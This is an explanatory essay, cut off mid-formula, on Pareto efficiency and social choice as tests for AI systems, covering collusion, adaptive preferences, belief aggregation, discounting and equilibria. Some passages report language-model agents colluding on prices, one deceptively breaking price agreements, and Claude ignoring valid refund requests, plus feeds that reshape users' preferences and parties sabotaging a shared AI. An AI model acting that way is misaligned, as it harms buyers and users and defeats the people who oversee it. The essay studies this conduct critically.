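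In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen recommends letting each claim qualify the other, and considering people's political values as well as their desires. Prude may want to keep the book from Lewd and still think the decision is Lewd's. Comparing how strongly they feel would not settle the matter, because Lewd's right to choose doesn't depend on how disgusted Prude is. They both want Prude to read the book, but for opposite reasons, much as two people with conflicting beliefs can agree to a bet, so their agreement is a weak reason to override that right.

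The paradox gives a good reason not to require efficiency in every case, but it does not apply when people care only about their own results. For example, if two passengers' self-driving cars both choose the congested road, a better choice of roads would not violate either passenger's rights.

### Deals at outsiders' expense

Two sellers who keep their prices high do better than two who compete, just as two players who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma do better than two who defect. If Pareto efficiency is judged only by the sellers' payoffs, a cartel passes the test and competition fails it, even though the sellers gain by charging buyers more.

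Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that language models can produce such prices without being told to collude. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this still happens when the sellers differ. They had agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit but did not know how demand depended on prices. The researchers told some agents to maximise long-term profit and others to care only about the short term.

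| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |

When the patient agents explained their prices, they emphasised avoiding price wars. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, though prices were higher with three sellers than with two. A difference in model size hardly helped buyers, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

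Agents can charge high prices without running a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts them. They tested for this by copying a market in the middle of a run and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price, for example from 1.81 to 1.63. They then compared the rival's next price in the copy with the rival's next price in the original. Of nine language-model agents that acted from prompts without further training, only one punished the cut. Most of the high prices came from fixed rules. For example, when the researchers multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which changes nothing of substance, some agents set prices at a different level relative to the competitive price.

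Tran and Yu also trained a small model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model learned to charge about the competitive price when trained against copies of itself, to keep prices at the monopoly level against a rival that copied its last price, and to match the cuts of a rival that undercut it. Agents trained against either the copying or the undercutting rival could earn the same cartel profits when paired with copies of themselves. Only agents trained against the undercutting rival enforced the high price, and they did so in just four of nine training runs.

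Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produces them. They are right about the buyers' losses, but the remedy depends on the cause. A regulator who tries to stop sellers from punishing one another will achieve nothing if none of them is doing so.

Collusion can also hurt the sellers. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in simulated auctions with several buyers and sellers, and found that more frequent collusion went with lower profits for sellers. Where buyers also paid more, both sides lost, and a Pareto test would detect the waste.

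The Pareto test can give odd results if it counts only the competitors. In a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, three AI models each ran a vending machine on the same street for a year. According to Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine*, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to charge at least $2.15 a drink, then charged $2.14 itself. Claude dropped its prices to match, and over the whole simulation it broke 11 price agreements. Making promises in order to break them is bad conduct, and Claude also ignored customers' valid refund requests. But a price war gives customers cheaper drinks, and a test that counted only the three sellers would favour the price floor.

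Defenders can reply that the test should count the buyers too. It should, but counting them does not always rule out a cartel. Suppose a product costs 2 to make, three buyers value it at 10, 8 and 4, and everyone pays the same price. At a cartel price of 8, two of them buy, the sellers earn 12 and the buyers gain 2 in total. At a price of 2, the sellers earn nothing and the buyers gain 16. Lowering the price hurts the sellers, so the cartel price is efficient even when the buyers count. It is inefficient only if the buyers can compensate the sellers, for example by giving them 13 in return for the lower price, which would leave the buyers with 3 instead of 2. Competition law forbids cartels without requiring customers to compensate them, so it relies on a judgement about who should get the gains from trade.

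The problem may grow as AI systems get better at cooperating. The blog post *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* argues that independent AI systems could make reliable deals using reputations, deposits that a cheater would forfeit, and cryptographic proofs of what code each one is running, even if no one has solved the harder problem of controlling which goals an AI system ends up with. Such systems might reach outcomes that are efficient for themselves but benefit people only as far as the systems' goals happen to include them.

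### Preferences that adapt

Even a Pareto test that counts everyone's preferences takes those preferences as given. Sen objects that people often adjust their desires to what they can get. An exploited labourer or a wife in a very unequal society may come to terms with their situation and take pleasure in small achievements, but they are still deprived. If the wife no longer wants anything that would require her husband to give something up, the household passes the test.

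Sen noticed an example in data from Bengal in 1944, after the famine. Widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while widowers complained about it a great deal. Similarly, people in the Indian states with the worst health care and schooling typically report the least illness, and those in the best-provided states, such as Kerala, report the most. Sen therefore recommends looking at evidence such as undernutrition, diagnosed illness, illiteracy and death rates. He would judge how well off people are by their capabilities, meaning their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value.

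AI systems can also change what people want. Suppose two users each rate a varied news feed at 3 and an outrage feed at 1. After a year of the outrage feed, they might reverse those ratings. The outrage feed is inefficient by their original preferences, because both prefer the varied feed, but it is efficient by their new preferences, under which switching back would make both worse off. Training that rewards a system for satisfying its users can therefore favour a system that changes their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

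An evaluator could use people's preferences from before they encountered the system. This would flag the outrage feed, but it would also count a good teacher's influence on a student's tastes as a loss. It would not help the Bengali widows, whose expectations had adapted long before any test.

Some alignment researchers conclude that AI systems should follow shared normative standards suited to their roles instead of maximising preference satisfaction. We expect a doctor to follow standards of good care, and we don't excuse deception just because the patient ended up happy. People who want different things can still agree that an assistant should not manipulate them, that a pricing agent should not fix prices, and that private choices belong to the person who makes them. These standards give plausible answers in the examples of the outrage feed, the cartel and the two neighbours, which the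 Pareto test handles poorly.

But shared standards can be products of deprivation. Sen says that women may not perceive an inequality in a society where "asymmetric norms are quietly dominant", and an AI system that followed those norms would help maintain the inequality. Standards also conflict, and somebody has to decide which ones apply. Insisting on a standard that everyone affected would prefer to change needs a justification, and the Pareto condition at least draws attention to that.

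Measuring capabilities instead avoids relying on what people have learned to accept, but it can also make the Pareto test rule out fewer options. If a person counts as better off only when none of ten capabilities gets worse, the test for two people uses twenty rankings. When those rankings are independent, as in the counting example, more than 999 of the 1,000 options are efficient on average. Avoiding this requires weighing one capability against another, and Sen accepts that such comparisons will often be partial.

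Defenders of efficiency can answer that the test should use informed preferences, which are what people would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Yudkowsky similarly proposed an AI that does what humanity would want if it knew more. A widow who learned that a treatable illness was causing her tiredness might well want the treatment, and users who saw how a feed had changed them might want their old feed back. Arrangements that denied them these things without benefiting anyone else would then fail the test.

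Appealing to informed preferences is a good answer when the problem is ignorance. It is weaker against manipulation, because an AI system that chooses which facts to present, and in what order, can influence the result. Informed preferences are also harder to check than actual ones, because a principal can say whether an alternative suits them better now, but nobody can directly observe what they would say after ideal reflection. Defenders who adopt informed preferences therefore give up some of what made efficiency attractive, since principals may disagree about what each of them would want on reflection.

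## Does the weighted sum survive when people differ in beliefs or patience?

People who know the same facts can still assign different probabilities to what will happen next, and some are more willing to wait than others. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the whole group shares one set of probabilities, which excludes the first difference. Critch and Russell examine what a Pareto-efficient AI system does when its principals' probabilities differ, using the example of a robot that will divide a cake.

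### A bet on the colour of a cake

Alice and Bob jointly own the robot, which can give the whole cake to either of them or split it evenly. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each knows the other's belief, but neither has changed their mind.

An even split gives each of them 20. They could instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Both prefer this bet to the split, so the split is inefficient ex ante.

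A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet. If Alice has weight w and Bob has 1 − w, giving Alice the cake scores 30w, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w). The colour does not affect these scores. Bob gets the whole cake if w is below 1/3, Alice gets it if w is above 2/3, and they split it if w is in between.

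The colour could matter only for breaking ties, which occur at weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3. At 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob. Alice never gets more than half, so she expects at most 20 however the robot breaks the tie. The same is true of Bob at 2/3.

### How the weights change

Fixed weights do work if the robot applies them before it looks, to what each principal expects by their own beliefs. Because the robot can choose between policies at random, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of these expectations. With equal weights, that sum is

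Suppose Alice thinks red has a probability of 0.9 and green 0.1, while Bob thinks the reverse. If we weight them equally and use each person's own beliefs, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is: ½(0.9 × Alice's utility if red + 0.1 × Alice's utility if green) + ½(0.1 × Bob's utility if red + 0.9 × Bob's utility if green).

If the cake is red, only the two terms for a red cake still matter. With equal starting weights, Alice's term counts nine times as much as Bob's, so the robot gives her the cake. If the cake is green, the robot gives it to Bob. Any starting weight on Alice between about 0.18 and 0.82 leads to the same bet.

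Critch and Russell's theorem generalises this to a system that makes many observations and decisions. After each observation, the system multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal had assigned to the observation. It also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how an action will affect that principal. When everyone has the same beliefs, the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

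The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on Alice's side with a probability equal to her starting weight. If it lands on her side, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the right one to maximise. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and his utility is the right one. An efficient policy would be best for someone who could not see how the coin landed. With each observation, that person would revise the probability that it landed on Alice's side using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel that they were learning moral truths by observing the world.

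Small differences in belief can add up to a large difference in weights. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives each of ten observations a 60% chance while Bob gives each a 40% chance. If all ten occur, Alice's weight becomes about 58 times Bob's.

The result needs a correction for zero weights. Critch and Russell state in their lemma that a policy is efficient exactly when it maximises a sum with weights of zero or more, but when a weight is zero, a wasteful policy can also maximise the sum, as in the juice and bread example. Critch's earlier version avoids this problem by using weak efficiency. Requiring positive starting weights also solves it.

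A weight can still fall to zero later. If Bob is certain that the cake will be green and it turns out to be red, he permanently loses all his influence. The robot may then throw away something that only he wants, and the policy is still efficient ex ante because Bob assigned zero probability to a red cake.

### Should principals accept such a deal?

Critch argues that they must, or they will miss gains for both sides when they choose the policy. Critch and Russell are mainly concerned with two countries deciding whether to share control of a powerful AI system or race to build separate ones. If the countries disagree about the future, a policy that settles their bets makes sharing more attractive to both.

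However, the theorem assumes that the parties have already learned what they can from each other. If Alice has spoken to the baker, Bob should revise his beliefs instead of betting against her. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information.

The parties also have to report their beliefs honestly, but the rule does not reward honesty. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to believe that both colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, her weight is five times Bob's and she gets all of it. If it is green, Bob's weight is less than twice hers, so the robot splits it. Under her true beliefs, Alice expects 29 instead of 27. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an even split.

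### Why unanimity conflicts with a single set of beliefs

A robot that settles bets this way is not a group agent in the usual sense, because no single set of probabilities guides it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, describes a 1995 theorem showing that the conflict is general. Suppose a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the members differ enough in both beliefs and utilities. If the group follows every unanimous strict preference, it must take either its probabilities or its utilities from one member. Under the strong Pareto condition, no such group can exist.

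The cake example shows where the conflict comes from.

1. Treat each policy as an outcome and apply Harsanyi's reasoning to lotteries over policies. If the group respects unanimity, it must value a policy at a weighted sum of what Alice and Bob each expect from it.
2. One unit of utility for Alice must therefore count nine times as much if the cake is red as if it is green. For Bob, the ratio is one to nine.
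3. A group with one utility function and one probability q of a red cake has to use the same ratio for everybody, namely q to 1 − q.
4. So q must be 0.9 if Alice has any weight and 0.1 if Bob has any. They cannot both have weight.

Critch and Russell keep unanimity and give up the single set of beliefs. We could describe their robot as thinking both colours equally likely while caring nine times as much about Alice when the cake is red, which few people would choose as a moral principle.

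Mongin reports that most writers would rather give up unanimity. They usually argue that a group ought to be rational, which assumes that a group has to meet the same standards as a person. Without relying on this assumption, Mongin argues that somebody who decides for a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference is not a reason. If the members agree for contradictory reasons, their agreement gives the decision-maker nothing to rely on. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity.

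In Mongin's example, an organisation offers to build a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants expect the bridge to sweep away their old way of life, and welcome this. The others value the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but at most one group can be right about what it will do. He concludes that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

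This argument is strong when an outsider has to decide what is good for people. It is less clear that the argument should stop two adults from betting their own cake. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) accept a similar limit in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. They discuss two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel because each is at least 85% sure of winning. They argue that society should not use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not claim that society should stop it.

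*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such cases. A unanimous preference counts only if everyone could still have it while sharing the same beliefs. The cake bet fails because Alice prefers it to a split only if she thinks the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks that chance is below 1/3. A trade between someone who prefers apples and someone who prefers pears passes because neither person has to be mistaken.

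The bet also looks wasteful to anyone who is unsure of the colour. For example, an observer who gives red a 90% chance expects the bet to give Alice 27 and Bob 3. A lottery with a 70% chance that Alice gets the whole cake and a 30% chance of an even split would give Alice the same 27 but Bob 6. The bet is therefore inefficient by the observer's beliefs, even though it is efficient by the principals' separate beliefs.

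### Averaging beliefs in a duel

A group that has its own beliefs needs a way to form them from its members' beliefs. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) compares two methods using a version of the duel. Not fighting is worth 0 to both gentlemen, and winning is worth 1 to the winner. Gentleman 1 values losing at −5, but gentleman 2 is reckless and values it at 0. If they fight, there are three possibilities: gentleman 1 wins because he is stronger, gentleman 2 wins because he is stronger, or gentleman 2 wins because he has a better weapon. Gentleman 1 gives these probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and gentleman 2 gives them 15%, 15% and 70%.

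Both groups in the table average the gentlemen's utilities, so a win for gentleman 1 is worth 0.5 and a win for gentleman 2 is worth −2. One group pools the gentlemen's beliefs linearly, using ordinary averages, and the other logarithmically, using rescaled geometric averages. Then everyone learns that gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon.

| | Chance that 1 wins, before the news | Value of a duel | Chance that 1 wins, after the news | Value of a duel |
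|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 85% | 0.10 | 94% | 0.67 |
| Gentleman 2 | 15% | 0.85 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Group with ordinary averages | 50% | −0.75 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Group with geometric averages | 50% | −0.74 | 80% | 0.01 |

Before the news, both groups oppose a duel that both gentlemen want. After it, the group that uses ordinary averages also violates Bayes' rule. It started with probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%. Ruling out the last possibility should have raised the first to 83% and the value of a duel to 0.08, but averaging the gentlemen's new beliefs gives 72% and −0.19. The group could therefore plan to allow the duel if there was no better weapon, learn that there was none, and then forbid it.

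Geometric averages avoid this because the group's ratio between two probabilities depends only on each person's ratio between them. Gentleman 1 considers the first possibility 17 times as likely as the second, and gentleman 2 considers them equally likely, so the group's ratio is the square root of 17, or about 4.1. Ruling out the third possibility changes none of these ratios.

### What remains of unanimity

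Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep part of the Pareto condition. They require the group to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if the members agree on the probability of every possible result, so the condition does not apply to the duel. They prove that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of the members' probabilities, although the condition alone does not rule out negative weights.

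Surprisingly, a condition about agreed probabilities also determines how the group handles disagreement. The proof starts with an event that every member gives a 50% chance. Each member is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if the event doesn't happen. The group must then be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a 50% chance. The proof then extends this to all other events, using the fact that each member can divide any event into smaller ones of any probability.

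Dietrich weakens the condition further by applying it only when the members agree on every probability. He also requires that the group update by Bayes' rule and that small changes in the members' preferences cause only small changes in the group's. With at least three possible states of the world, these conditions imply that the group uses a weighted sum of utilities and a weighted geometric average of beliefs. If the members' utilities are fixed, the weights stay the same when their beliefs change.

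In the cake example, the group assigns a 50% chance to red under both methods. At equal weights, the group values the bet at a total of 30 and the split at 40, so it splits the cake. Alice and Bob each give up 7, by their own estimates, so that the group's beliefs are consistent.

Dietrich's weaker condition also avoids a problem with the restricted one, which is that people can agree about a probability for contradictory reasons. In his example, some voters believe that Brexit will harm the British economy because government advisers said so and were right, while others believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Their agreement is no better founded than the agreement about the bridge.

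Neither the ordinary nor the geometric average of people's probabilities can replace sharing information. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn and put it back, without seeing the other's ball. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, so each gives a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. Both averages are therefore 10%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from their answers that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

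Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, conclude that one theorem should not settle both how much each person's interests count and how to combine people's beliefs. The first is an ethical question, while the best answer to the second depends on who knows what. They therefore apply unanimity only to gambles on events whose probabilities people nearly agree on, even if their other beliefs are very different. For example, people may disagree about a quantity and still give each value of its hundredth decimal digit a chance of about one in ten. This limited unanimity is enough to prove that the group must maximise a weighted sum of utilities, and it leaves open how the group forms its beliefs.

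### Members who differ in patience

Differences in patience cause a similar problem even when people agree about the facts. A discount factor is the number by which a person multiplies a future utility for each year of delay. Suppose two people, one with a discount factor of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, share everything they consume and get the same utility from it. They give each other equal weight.

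| Option | Value to the patient member | Value to the impatient member | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 next year | 12.6 | 7 | 9.8 |
| 10 in one year | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| 14 in two years | 11.34 | 3.5 | 7.42 |

The group takes 10 now instead of 14 next year, but it plans to wait when the same choice is a year away. If it applies equal weights again next year, it will take the 10 after all. Neither member would reverse a choice like this.

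If the group discounted everything at the average factor, 0.7, its choices would be consistent, but it would sometimes overrule both members. Suppose they can have 4.7 more now and 10 more in two years by giving up 14 next year. The patient member values this change at 4.7 − 12.6 + 8.1 = 0.2, and the impatient member values it at 4.7 − 7 + 2.5 = 0.2. At a factor of 0.7, the group values it at 4.7 − 9.8 + 4.9 = −0.2 and rejects it.

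Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, use changes of this kind to prove a general theorem. If everyone has a different discount factor, a group that respects unanimity and is time consistent must follow one member's preferences alone. They note that this resembles Mongin's result, with years in place of states of the world and discount factors in place of probabilities.

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, object that this definition of consistency combines two requirements. A group is time consistent if it never wants to abandon its plan. It is time invariant if it evaluates the future the same way every year. A single person with a constant discount factor satisfies both. Millner and Heal prove that a group can be time consistent and still take every member into account, provided it multiplies each member's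 weight by that member's discount factor every year.

In the example, the weights after one year are 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64% to 36%. The group then values 14 a year later at about 10.6, which is more than the 10 available at once, so it waits as planned. The patient member's relative weight keeps growing, and after ten years it is about 357 times the other member's.

The rule closely resembles Critch and Russell's, under which Alice and Bob each expect to gain influence and one of them will be surprised. Here, the impatient member knows from the start that they will lose influence, and accepts this because the early years matter most to them.

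The objection to spurious unanimity also has less force here. If Alice and Bob disagree about the cake, its colour will be evidence against one of their beliefs, but no observation can show that impatience is a mistake unless it comes from a belief about how long one will live. Jackson and Yariv cite Canadian data suggesting that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will.

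Jackson and Yariv also asked laboratory subjects to choose payments for other people with different discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects favoured early payments more strongly when those payments were immediate, and fewer than 2% chose consistently. Millner and Heal reply that each subject made only one-off choices, so the experiment could not show whether subjects would abandon a plan. They also cite a study of household spending that rejected fixed weights with a common discount factor but found considerable support for weights that change as their rule requires.

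### When someone wants to reopen the deal

When people differ in beliefs or patience, a fixed weighted sum survives if the group applies it once, at the start, to each member's expected utility over the whole period. The weights change only when the group restates the same plan in terms of the remaining decisions. The dispute is about whether a plan chosen at the start should govern later decisions and whether anyone can hold the group to it.

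Bob has a good argument for reopening the deal when the cake turns out to be red. An even split would lower Alice's utility by 10 and raise his by 20. An ex post judge who counts them equally would agree with him, and would have agreed with Alice if the cake had been green. Giving Alice the whole cake is still Pareto-efficient ex post, because any other split would make her worse off, so Bob has to appeal to fairness or total utility.

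Alice can reply that Bob accepted the risk because he hoped to take her share. If both expect the loser to succeed in demanding an even split, the bet is worth only 20 to each. If the loser succeeds half the time, it is worth 23.5. Critch and Russell say that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled. Two countries sharing an AI system would find it much harder to uphold such a contract than two people sharing a cake, because the loser could be giving up all influence over the system and might prefer to sabotage it.

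To illustrate differences in patience, Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her half and Bertha has saved most of hers. A planner who weighted them equally again at that point would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, and if Bertha had expected it, she would have had less reason to save. In this case the original division should stand, and property rights are enough to enforce it.

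The argument is weaker when one generation replaces another. Millner and Heal also describe a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Each generation decides how much to extract, and later generations are unlikely to feel bound by their predecessors' plans. An AI system that managed the oil for a century could enforce the first generation's plan, but most of the people living under it would never have agreed to the weights.

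## Can agents with their own goals reach efficient outcomes?

A plan chosen at the start works only if somebody can hold the parties to it. If nobody can, each agent pursues its own goals, and the natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma shows that an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. But the loss is much smaller in many games, and changing the rules or the agents can reduce it.

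### How far equilibria fall short

Computer scientists measure the loss from selfish behaviour with a ratio called the price of anarchy. When the parties bear costs, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. When they receive utilities, it is the highest possible total utility divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium achieves the best possible total.

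The standard example comes from the economist Arthur Pigou, who described it in 1920. Drivers choose between two roads to the same town. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours if a share x of the drivers use it, so it never takes more than an hour. In equilibrium everybody uses the narrow road and spends an hour on it. If only a share x used it, the average time would be

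x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = x² − x + 1,

which is lowest when x is 1/2. The average is then 3/4 of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3.

The equilibrium is also Pareto-inefficient, because half the drivers could save half an hour without delaying the others. It is still weakly efficient, because no single division of the drivers shortens everyone's trip: anyone on the wide road still spends an hour there. If drivers took turns on the wide road, they would all save time on average.

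Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, shows that the worst-case price of anarchy is 4/3 for road networks with many small drivers, as long as each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. With only a few drivers, each of whom noticeably affects the traffic, the worst case is 5/2. The price of anarchy can be higher when delays rise more steeply. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, it would be about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the power increases.

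An equilibrium can be Pareto-efficient even when the price of anarchy is above 1. When the two self-driving cars both choose the motorway, they get 3 each, while sending one car each way gives a total of 8. The ratio is again 4/3, but the equilibrium is efficient if each car must settle on one road. The ratio also depends on the zero and unit chosen for each party's utility. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma changes nobody's preferences but lowers the ratio from 6/2 = 3 to 26/22, or about 1.2. The measure suits traffic because travel time has a natural zero and a common unit.

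Agents' equilibria can be much more efficient than the theoretical worst case. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) studies auctions among language models in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. In theory, such an auction can lose up to 1/e, or about 37%, of the highest possible welfare. In a market built from a dataset of existing models, a typical equilibrium reached 99.2% of the maximum, and one picked for being bad reached 98.8%. In small random markets where the theory guaranteed only about 63%, the bad equilibria reached about 82%. These figures describe equilibria, and real models might not bid this way.

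### What self-interested play maximises

In some games, whenever any one player changes strategy, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's utility. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the term "potential games" for these in 1996. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game.

| Outcome | Potential | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0 | 6 |
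| Only one player defects | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 3 | 2 |

The first player to defect raises their own payoff from 3 to 5, so the potential rises by 2. The second raises theirs from 0 to 1, so the potential rises by 1. The potential keeps rising as long as players make changes that benefit themselves. Because there are finitely many outcomes, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. In this game, however, the players' total payoff falls with each defection. A group can therefore behave as if it were maximising a single function, even though that function doesn't measure the group's welfare.

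Pigou's roads also have a potential, x²/2 + (1 − x), where x is the share of drivers on the narrow road. Drivers' choices lower it because it measures costs. It is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road, whereas total delay is lowest when half of them do. The two minimums differ because a driver joining the narrow road ignores the delay this causes everyone already on it.

A toll can close the gap. Suppose drivers on the narrow road pay a toll worth x hours of their time, which is the delay each one imposes on the others. Their travel time and toll then add up to 2x hours, so drivers split evenly between the roads. The toll alone makes no driver better off, because each still bears a total cost of one hour, in time or in time and money. If the authority shares the revenue equally among all drivers, each driver's total cost falls to 3/4 of an hour.

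### Repeating the game

Players who meet again can reward and punish each other. Each player multiplies a payoff that comes one round later by a number δ, which can represent impatience or the chance of another round. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever.

1. Cooperating in every round is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which is 3/(1 − δ).
2. Defecting now gives 5, followed by 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ).
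3. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 0.5.

The players must not know which round is the last. If they did, they would both defect in that round, so neither could reward cooperation in the round before it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they would defect from the start.

Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two players who always defect are still in equilibrium, since neither gains by cooperating with someone who never will. They could also cooperate only every other round and average 2 each. If δ is at least 0.85, the players can even sustain a pattern in which player 1 exploits player 2 every other round and both cooperate in between. This pattern is efficient and averages 4 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2, who accepts it because the alternative is permanent mutual defection.

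### Agents that care about one another

Another remedy is to change what the agents want. Suppose each player in the one-shot dilemma puts weight L on the other's payoff and 1 − L on their own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − L), so cooperating is better when L is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5L and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when L is above 0.2.

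| Weight on the other player | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibrium without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | defect | defect | both defect |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | defect | cooperate | one player exploits the other |
| Above 0.4 | cooperate | cooperate | both cooperate |

In the middle range, each player cares enough about the other to accept being exploited, but not enough to pass up a chance to exploit. An outcome where one player exploits the other is efficient, but the victim gets 0 instead of the 1 they would get if both players were completely selfish. In another equilibrium, the players randomise. At L = 0.3, each cooperates half the time and gets 2.25 on average, which is inefficient. If only one player cares about the other, that player is exploited whenever their own weight is above 0.2 and the other's is below 0.4.

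Caring more about each other's payoffs doesn't help players who, like the two scheduling assistants, have no conflict but each expect the other to choose the worse option. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. Even if both want only to maximise the total, both choosing B is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to A alone lowers the total from 2 to 0.

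Learning can steer agents towards an equilibrium that is worse for all of them. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) explains why with the stag hunt game. Both players get 4 if they choose A and 2 if they choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets 0. Early in training, each agent acts roughly at random, so A earns an average of 2 and B earns 2.5. Each agent therefore learns to choose B more often, which makes A even less attractive to the other.

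Their algorithm trains each agent as if the others will do whatever is best for it. This worked in all 21 distinct two-by-two games in which the players share a favourite outcome. The approach depends on the players having no conflict of interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent would expect the other to cooperate, so both would defect in the hope of a payoff of 5.

### A paradox about altruists

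In 1957, the mathematician Claude Berge introduced an equilibrium concept that goes further than weighing other people's payoffs. In a Berge equilibrium, each player's opponents together do as well as they can for that player, given the player's own strategy. Mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game above, both players choosing B is still a Berge equilibrium, because when one player chooses B, the other can't do better for them than to choose B too.

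Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, ask whether such altruists would be easier to govern. They consider a planner who does not know people's preferences and has to design a procedure, such as a voting rule, whose equilibria lead to exactly the outcomes that the planner's goal recommends, whatever those preferences are. Savva and colleagues prove that if people may rank the options in any strict order, the only weakly efficient goals that a planner can achieve with Berge altruists are dictatorships, which always choose one fixed person's favourite option.

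The difficulty is that one procedure has to work in many situations. Take two situations with different preferences, and suppose Ana acts as she would in an equilibrium of the first while everyone else acts as they would in an equilibrium of the second. Under her preferences in the first situation, Ana cannot prefer this outcome to the first equilibrium, because the others were already doing their best for her. Under their preferences in the second situation, nobody else can prefer it to the second equilibrium, because their opponents, including Ana, were already doing their best. The planner has to find an outcome that meets these limits for every pair of situations.

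This double limit applies to self-interested players only in groups of two. With three or more, a planner can achieve an efficient goal that is not a dictatorship, such as a "king-maker" rule in which one person picks who will decide. Savva and colleagues also prove that with self-interested players, a planner can achieve every goal that they can achieve with Berge altruists, and some goals that they can't achieve with Berge altruists.

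The theorem concerns procedures that must work for all possible preferences and have no bad equilibria, so it does not show that altruism makes any particular game worse. Savva and colleagues cite earlier work with weaker requirements, in which more altruism moved spending on public goods closer to the efficient level. Still, the theorem is a reason not to assume that agents who cooperate well in a prisoner's dilemma will also make good decisions as a group.

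### How much concern is enough when a resource is scarce

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, calculate how much concern a group of AI agents needs to share a limited resource, such as the number of requests a service accepts per minute. Each of n agents demands an amount xᵢ. If the total demand X exceeds the capacity C, everyone pays an equal share of a penalty:

Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n) × max(0, X − C).

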